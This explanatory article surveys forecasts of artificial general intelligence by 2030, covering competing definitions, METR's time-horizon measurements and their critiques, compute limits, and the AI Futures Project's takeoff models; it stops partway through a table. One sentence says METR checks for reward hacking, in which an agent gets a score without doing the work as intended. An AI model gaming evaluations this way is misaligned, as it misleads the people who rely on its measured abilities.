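# Artificial general intelligence by 2030: forecasts and scenarios

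## What a forecast of AGI by 2030 predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people do. People have been trying for decades to predict when it will arrive, and in the past ten years this work has become a small field. AI researchers answer surveys about it, analysts extend measured trends, forecasting groups build simulations, and governments commission scenarios for planning. Many of these forecasts and scenarios end at 2030.

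As of December 2026, AI systems already do research-level mathematics and much of the work that people do at a computer. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the best-known problems in mathematics. OpenAI says that a stronger, unreleased model produced the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it.

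After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same of his own company's model. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out, and the field has no generally accepted test. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser asked several researchers about AGI's arrival and got dates years apart. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet first, so he does not count today's models. The forecast "AGI by 2030" has therefore already come true by Agüera y Arcas's standard but remains open by Bach's.

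### Three definitions and one awkward machine

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has since become less exact. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI but sets a slightly lower bar. Under this definition, AGI need only match people at most economically valuable work, across many different fields. It emphasises measurable performance on tasks and gives less weight to whether the system pursues goals by itself. A system that matches a good accountant but waits for instructions at each step could meet RAND's definition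 but not OpenAI's.

The largest survey of AI researchers used a much stricter wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore any advantage people have merely for being human, such as being able to sit on a jury. Because of the cost condition, a machine that outperforms every surgeon at ten times the price does not qualify.

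Grace and colleagues call this high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, but other sources define the abbreviation differently. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which is based on a 2019 survey, HLMI stands for human-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The list of tasks comes from O\*NET, a database of occupations. In one chapter, Sarma and colleagues use HLMI for a third threshold, taken from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which is machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. Comparing HLMI dates across surveys therefore requires checking how each survey worded its definition.

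The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, measures AI's abilities instead of defining a single threshold of work. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that the OECD chose this approach because a modern economy contains thousands of distinct tasks, most of which draw on several abilities at once, while there are few basic abilities. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts built nine indicators, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago. At level 5, AI reproduces every aspect of the corresponding human ability, and the OECD suggests level 5 on all nine indicators as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. The ratings below come from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*.

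| Indicator | What it covers | Level in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Understanding and producing speech and text | 3 |
| Social interaction | Reading social cues and responding to them, in person as well as in text | 2 |
| Problem solving | Reasoning in several steps, predicting, explaining | 2 |
| Creativity | Intentionally producing work that is new, valuable and surprising | 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Checking one's own reasoning and knowing what one does not know | 2 |
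| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquiring, storing and retrieving knowledge | 3 |
| Vision | Interpreting scenes under varied conditions | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | Handling objects | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | Acting independently in a natural environment | 2 |

These ratings are two years old, which is a long time in this field, and they always depended partly on judgement. Good tests exist for language and vision, but the OECD had to rely largely on its experts to rate creativity and social interaction. It also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. The scales are also inconsistent about hallucination, the false statements that AI systems present as fact. The problem disappears only at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but the metacognition scale places critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3.

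Suppose a system does every desk job, from bookkeeping to research, better and more cheaply than people do, but can barely fold a towel. It is AGI if the definition covers only cognitive work. Under OpenAI's or RAND's wording, the answer depends on what "most" refers to. If, to use invented figures, desk work earns 65% of all wages but takes up 45% of all working hours, the system does most of the work measured by wages but not by hours. Neither organisation specifies which measure to use. The system very probably fails the 90% threshold, since O\*NET's list includes many physical tasks, and it certainly fails under Grace and colleagues' wording because it cannot do physical jobs such as wiring houses.

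On the OECD's scales it might score 5 for language and problem solving but 2 for physical manipulation, so it would fail there as well. It could also lose marks for social interaction, because the OECD counts embodiment as part of that ability. OECD staff describe a similar case in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). They give the AI in their fastest main scenario a 5 on seven indicators and a 4 on the two physical ones, and reserve the name AGI for a variant that scores 5 on all nine.

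The OECD scales and the 90% definition could also be met without any single machine being general. The OECD rates the state of the art in each area, whichever system achieves it, so nine fives could belong to nine different machines. Its 3 for creativity, for example, rests on AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while it rates typical language models at 2. The 90% definition lets machines pass collectively. The same issue came up in September 2026, when the AGI Society declined to credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof because another model had found it.

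### A capability, its use and its effects

People who share a definition of AGI may still have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events. First, a system with the capability exists somewhere, most likely inside the company that built it. Later, the capability becomes part of widely used products and ways of working. Later still, it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. By OpenAI's account, its unreleased mathematics system had reached the first stage in September 2026 but not the second.

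The gaps can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with the speed of software, noting that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the delay with electricity came after factories had access to motors, while they worked out how to reorganise around them. User numbers measure how fast a new capability spreads, not how long that reorganisation will take with AI. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that sufficiently capable AI might help to deploy itself, which is a better argument for a short gap.

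AI researchers mostly forecast the first event, while economists mostly forecast the third, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

Survey forecasts may refer to an earlier event than any of the three. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and for narrower tasks they defined feasible as something that one of the best-resourced labs could build in less than a year if it chose to. By that standard, a milestone can be reached before anyone has built the machine. But some respondents may not have followed the instruction. Their median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation, although the two descriptions refer to nearly the same event. One explanation that Grace and colleagues consider is that some people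 pictured actual adoption when they read about occupations.

A dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used, so Sarma and colleagues would tie safety measures to the arrival of the capability and let labour and education policy follow observed economic effects. The OECD (2026) also separates capabilities from their effects in its work on jobs. It calculates how close current AI comes to the abilities that each occupation needs, but does not predict what will happen to the occupation, which also depends on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice.

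### Timelines, scenarios and conditions

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, usually given as probabilities spread over dates. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and it may have no probability attached. Hobbs and colleagues wrote four scenarios for AI in 2030 and called all of them plausible, but declined to say how likely each was, so the set would not be refuted if three of the four did not happen.

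Each detail an author adds to a scenario makes it easier to picture and plan for, but less likely to come true in full. The lower probability may not matter much to planners. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence ministries prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and they recommend treating AGI forecasts the same way.

Many timelines are also conditional. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave their dates for HLMI assuming that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Suppose a respondent gives a milestone a 50% chance by a certain year on that assumption, thinks the assumption is 80% likely to hold, and would give the milestone only a 10% chance otherwise. The unconditional forecast, which accounts for disruptions such as a war or a financial crash, is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%.

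Governments could use another kind of conditional forecast. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any decision would change that figure. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to say how their timelines would change with different investment, strategy or diplomacy.

### The most likely year and the middle year

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over years, but newspapers usually print only one of those years, and which one they choose makes a large difference. The distribution below is invented, but its shape is typical.

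| AGI arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 18% | 26% |
| 2029 | 14% | 40% |
| 2030 | 11% | 51% |
| 2031–2035 | 24% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is the very end of 2030. The median is later because the distribution is skewed to the right. AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive any number of years from now, so the probability is concentrated in the early years and then declines gradually. An average would not be useful, since there is some probability that AGI never arrives.

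Someone who held this view could truthfully say that 2028 is the most likely year for AGI, that AGI has only an 18% chance of arriving that year, and that there is a 25% chance it won't arrive by the end of 2035. The phrase "by 2030" is also ambiguous, since the probability is 40% if the deadline is the start of the year and 51% if it is the end.

The press has already made this kind of mistake. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed narrative in which AI development runs out of control within a few years. Several newspapers later reported that the group had postponed its prediction. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that these reports had compared an old mode with a new median. The group defines AGI as AI that at least matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.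 When the narrative appeared, two of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had medians of 2028 and 2031 for AGI. By January 2026 their medians were December 2030 and January 2035. Comparing the 2027 in the title with Kokotajlo's later median gives a delay of about three and a half years. Comparing his two medians gives about two and a half years, which is still a real change in his forecast.

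### Why 2030

Many forecasts stop at 2030 partly because governments tend to plan about five years ahead, so a paper drafted for them in 2025 tends to end there. The year is also a round number.

Much of AI's progress has come from rapid growth in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that training compute can keep growing at its recent pace until about 2030, when the supply of electric power may begin to limit it. If those estimates are roughly right, extending current trends is a more reliable way to forecast the years before 2030 than the years after.

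## Extrapolating measured trends

The simplest way to forecast AI is to find a quantity that has grown steadily, fit a curve to it and extend the curve. This method needs no theory of intelligence, but it assumes that the growth will continue and that the quantity is related to what people mean by AGI.

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR had noticed that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task) often had the skills for each step but failed to string many steps together. The time experts needed for a task predicted well whether a model would succeed at it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports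 that the AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a success criterion that a computer can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience then do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports that METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours.

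METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. If nobody tried a task or nobody finished it, a researcher estimates the length.

The AI agent then makes several independent attempts at each task, and each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work as intended. METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. For a task of length t, it is:

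chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Each model has its own h and β, and METR picks the values that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR turns the equation around to get the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at success rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

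For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR first measured time horizons of 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong forum post, reports these figures. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), which makes β about 0.8. With that slope, GPT-5 has roughly a one-in-four chance at an eight-hour task, but its 90% horizon is only about nine minutes.

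GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. GPT-5's success rate also varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From doubling times to dates

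METR's original measurements showed the time horizon of the leading models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228. The suite now has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only 5 of those have measured human times. On this suite, the doubling time for models released since 2023 is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days.

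| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes only because METR changed the tests. The first five rows also predate March 2026, when METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth. The last row includes the correction, and its interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

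In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update in November, added much longer tasks. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

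A quantity that doubles every D days grows by a factor of 2^(365/D) in a year, so small differences in D produce large differences in the forecast. The last column below starts from a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. It gives the date when the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about one person's working year.

| Doubling time | Based on | Growth per year | Reaches a working year |
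|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Original suite, models since 2019 | 3.3 times | About the end of 2029 |
| 131 days | Suite 1.1, models since 2023 | 6.9 times | Autumn 2028 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 10 times | Mid-2028 |
| 89 days | Suite 1.1, models since 2024 | 17 times | Early 2028 |

Even the slowest of these rates reaches that point by about the start of 2030. Uncertainty about the starting point shifts the date less than one might expect. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, which is under four doublings, or about 16 months at the 131-day rate.

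The argument for AGI by 2030 from this trend depends mainly on whether the growth can continue and whether a system that can do a year-long task from METR's suite could also do most other cognitive work. It depends much less on the exact length of today's horizon.

### Whether the growth can continue

Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated in 2024 that runs about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030. If growth continued at that rate, runs would reach that size around late 2029, a little over six and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

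Epoch AI looked at what might stop this growth first. Electric power seemed the tightest limit, since a training run of that size would need several gigawatts, roughly the output of several nuclear reactors. Chip production came next, because only a few factories can make the memory and do the advanced packaging that AI chips need. Data could also run short. The stock of human-written text is finite, so developers would have to rely more on images, video and AI-generated material.

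An estimate like this shows how big a training run could be, but not how capable the resulting model would be or whether any company would pay for it. The horizon has also recently grown faster than compute, about sevenfold a year compared with fourfold, so something besides the size of training runs must have helped.

Reinforcement learning is the most likely explanation for any speed-up in AI progress. A model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three measures of AI progress, concentrated in those two fields. A fourth measure showed no similar speed-up, but it had too little early data to be conclusive.

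This source of growth may not last. While reinforcement learning is a small part of a training budget, a company can increase it much faster than the total budget. As an invented example, suppose reinforcement learning takes 10% of the compute and grows tenfold a year while total compute grows fourfold. Its share then rises 2.5 times a year and reaches 100% in about two and a half years, after which it can grow only as fast as the total. A trend fitted to those years would overstate later growth. If the horizon fell back to doubling every seven months, the first row of the table would apply. AI that speeds up AI research could counteract this slowdown.

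### Running out of hard tasks

A benchmark, or standard test, is saturated once the best models solve nearly all of it, which leaves better models little room to score higher. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that scores also lose meaning when test questions leak into training data. They propose that governments fund tests that change continually and keep some questions secret.

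A time horizon is attractive partly because it has no maximum in principle, but METR can only measure it by finding tasks that the model fails. Cotra's post reports that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that should take people more than eight hours. Version 1.1 of METR's task suite has no task longer than 30 hours.

A few tasks can therefore change the result substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine learning tasks at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

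The logistic curve can produce odd results near the top of the range. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so when a model does fail a few, the fitted slope becomes shallower, which also raises the estimate for long tasks. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, though they can also double the 80% horizons.

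The measurements of how long tasks take humans are also imprecise. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Errors of that size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length has been overestimated. Correcting for this might cut the leading horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

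In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found an error in the opposite direction. METR ignores the people who tried a task and failed, so it underestimates how hard some tasks are. Counting those failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would matter more because it would change the doubling time. METR may have introduced such an error by, for instance, giving the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, but ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data.

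The choice of tasks has a larger effect. For models since 2023, METR's old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days, compared with 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

A more basic doubt is whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that they are. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was an hour in 2025, so some of the fast growth since 2023 may come from models passing through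 this easier range. That would be a reason to trust the 131-day figure a little less.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, so claims of "exponential" progress always depend on the measure. METR defends its exponential more modestly, on the grounds that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because there was no sign of levelling off yet and the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential. That is a fair reason not to predict when growth will end, but it is not evidence that growth will last until 2030.

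### Half the time

Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how easily someone can spot a failure and how serious the consequences would be. If a program has a good set of tests, the user can catch failures and run the agent again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts would probably not have helped much with those.

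Critics want horizons measured at a 99% success rate. The formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but this extrapolates into a region where the curve fits badly. METR replies that measuring 99% properly would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result. It adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If that's right, requiring more reliability delays the forecast without changing the growth rate. GPT-5's horizon is 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a gap of about two and a half doublings, or 11 months at the 131-day rate. The gap between 137 minutes and half a minute is about eight doublings, or nearly three years. For work where mistakes are expensive, a delay of that length moves the forecast from before 2030 to after it.

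### Clean tasks and messy work

METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real jobs. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and produce results that no program can score. METR's first paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when it was checked automatically.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project. An eight-hour task in the suite is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in eight hours, and someone who knew the code well might need far less. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR let its human testers use AI on some of the machine learning tasks. This help makes people faster, so a model's horizon looks shorter.

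AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents do on real tasks from the company's researchers. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. The first figure suggests a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours for OpenAI's research work, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks.

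Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made the comparison at 80% success. METR had not measured the models in question, so Naam estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Part of this gap may come from comparing a projection with a measurement. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks inside a company may be impossible. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would have to solve 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but it is hard to explain a factor of 33 this way. Epoch AI got a similar impression when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks in its office. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

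How much this gap matters for AGI by 2030 depends on whether it stays constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months at the 131-day rate. If horizons on messy work grow as fast as METR's, the autumn 2028 date in the table becomes summer 2030 for messy work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different starting points, which is some evidence that the gap is constant. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude adds 14 months at 131 days per doubling.

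Naam believes that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, the projected date for messy work would keep getting later, and extending METR's curve would be little help in forecasting AI's effect on most jobs. But this is four months of data from one company, and the mix of tasks that employees give to AI can change quickly as they learn what it can do.

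METR's November update tried to measure progress on tasks that are hard to verify. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Two ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

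## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Some forecasters model the research that drives AI progress instead of taking the growth rate from past trends. In their models, researchers improve AI, and better AI then does more of the research. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. Forecasters call this a takeoff. A weak loop would speed up research only temporarily.

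### The loop in one equation

Two things hold the loop back. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work, and most ideas need testing on expensive computers. A simple equation can include both. It follows the assumptions that Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses for a rough calculation:

growth rate of A = k × √(L × C) / A^β

A is the quality of the algorithms, meaning how much they get out of a given amount of compute. L is research labour by people and AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. Because of the square root, four times the labour with the same compute only doubles the pace of progress. β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and k is a constant.

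While people do all the research, companies can keep A growing steadily by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the algorithms become twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(0.5 − β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β − 0.5) times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

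| Doubling of A | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| 3rd | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| 5th | 5.2 | 12 | 27.6 |
| 10th | 1.8 | 12 | 78 |

When β is 0.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into five years and four months. That can't happen, so some limit that the equation leaves out must eventually slow progress. When β is 0.8, the tenth doubling takes six and a half years. The algorithms still improve, but the loop contributes less and less, and faster progress would require more chips. Nobody has measured β well for AI research, partly because companies rarely publish how much effort went into each improvement.

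Full automation is also the most favourable case. If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes coding ten times faster, the researcher's work as a whole becomes only 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the overall speed. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore about how soon AI can do the remaining parts of research, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

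### Early models and the curve behind *AI 2027*

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a forecast based on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, using comparisons with the human brain, a human lifetime of learning and the whole of evolution, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much compute. The median forecast was around 2050. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve steadily, without AI speeding up the research. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, included that speedup in a model in which AI gradually takes over more tasks, including research tasks. Davidson's central estimate was about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them.

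The AI Futures Project built its own simulation for *AI 2027* to predict when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply. One of the simulation's two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizon to the length such a coder would need. The forecasters gave about a 40% probability that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before.

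The computational physicist titotal calculated in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the horizon on that curve becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. The doubling times then shrink, as in the β = 0.2 column above, and add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035.

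The faster-than-exponential curve also makes the forecast depend much less on the time horizon a superhuman coder is assumed to need. Eli Lifland thought it would need ten years, while another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, thought six weeks would be enough. With a working year of 2,000 hours, those thresholds differ by a factor of 80. If the horizon keeps doubling every 4.5 months, the longer threshold takes 28 months more to reach than the shorter one. On the faster-than-exponential curve, it takes less than eight months more.

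The 10% rate was therefore one of the most important numbers in the model, but the forecasters had given it no uncertainty and little justification. titotal showed that the data could do little to help them choose. Two curves, both faster than exponential, fitted METR's measurements about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by between 3% and 30%. The second method had a different problem. The write-up described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks, but the code never used the fit. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

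Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of these corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. Lifland's revised model treated the 10% as uncertain. The two did not accept that the criticisms overturned the model's main conclusions, and they argued that publishing a flawed model at least lets other people see the reasoning and improve on it. They also defended the shape of the curve. They said that, for people, going from week-long to year-long tasks may require fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones, and that an AI better than any human might have no limit on the length of tasks it can do. But titotal doubts that this applies to language models, which have far more examples of short tasks than long ones to learn from.

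titotal has the better of the argument about the curve. The authors' reasons make some acceleration plausible, but they don't support a specific rate, and the date depended on that rate. Lifland seems not to have trusted the output completely either. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030, to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 Lifland wrote that 2030 now looked more right.

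This scrutiny came from one blogger working in their spare time. Sarma and colleagues argue that institutions independent of the AI companies should give models this influential the kind of adversarial testing that climate and economic models get.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

On the last day of 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old simulation. The new model represents the loop directly:

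1. Human programmers and AI agents together supply coding labour.
2. Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments a company can run.
3. "Research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, determines how much the company gets from each one.
4. The results improve its algorithms, though each further improvement takes more work.
5. Better algorithms and more training compute produce a more capable AI, which then supplies more coding labour and, later, research taste.

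The model's first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is an AI that can also replace the company's researchers. The third is AGI, which the group calls "top-expert-dominating AI". The last is superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

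Each author chooses a range for every parameter, and a computer then runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. The authors have much more evidence for some parameters than for others.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Growth of compute and staff | Past figures, extended with forecasts of investment |
| Current pace of AI progress | The Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year |
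| How much AI speeds up coding today | A trial, staff surveys and private estimates, weighed by judgement |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Early results from one evaluation, weighed by judgement |
| How much better the top researchers' taste is | Mostly judgement |
| What level of ability makes an Automated Coder | Mostly judgement |

The last row matters most for the date. The December version measured that level by time horizon, which its authors later called a "huge" weakness. They did not know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also disagreed about how much faster than exponentially the horizon would grow, the subject of titotal's main objection to the old model.

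### Revisions in both directions

The new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributes much of the delay to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it had automated all coding. titotal had earlier run the old model backward and found that it overestimated this speedup.

In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update moved the forecasts only slightly earlier, but it changed their basis by adding coding uplift and revenue as measures that could replace the time horizon.

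Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now U, the Automated Coder needs an uplift of V, and uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, then:

months until the Automated Coder = D × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for U, 20 for V and five months for D. The ratio is 19, or about 4.2 doublings, which at five months each take 21 months from August 2026. The table changes one number at a time.

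| Assumption | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
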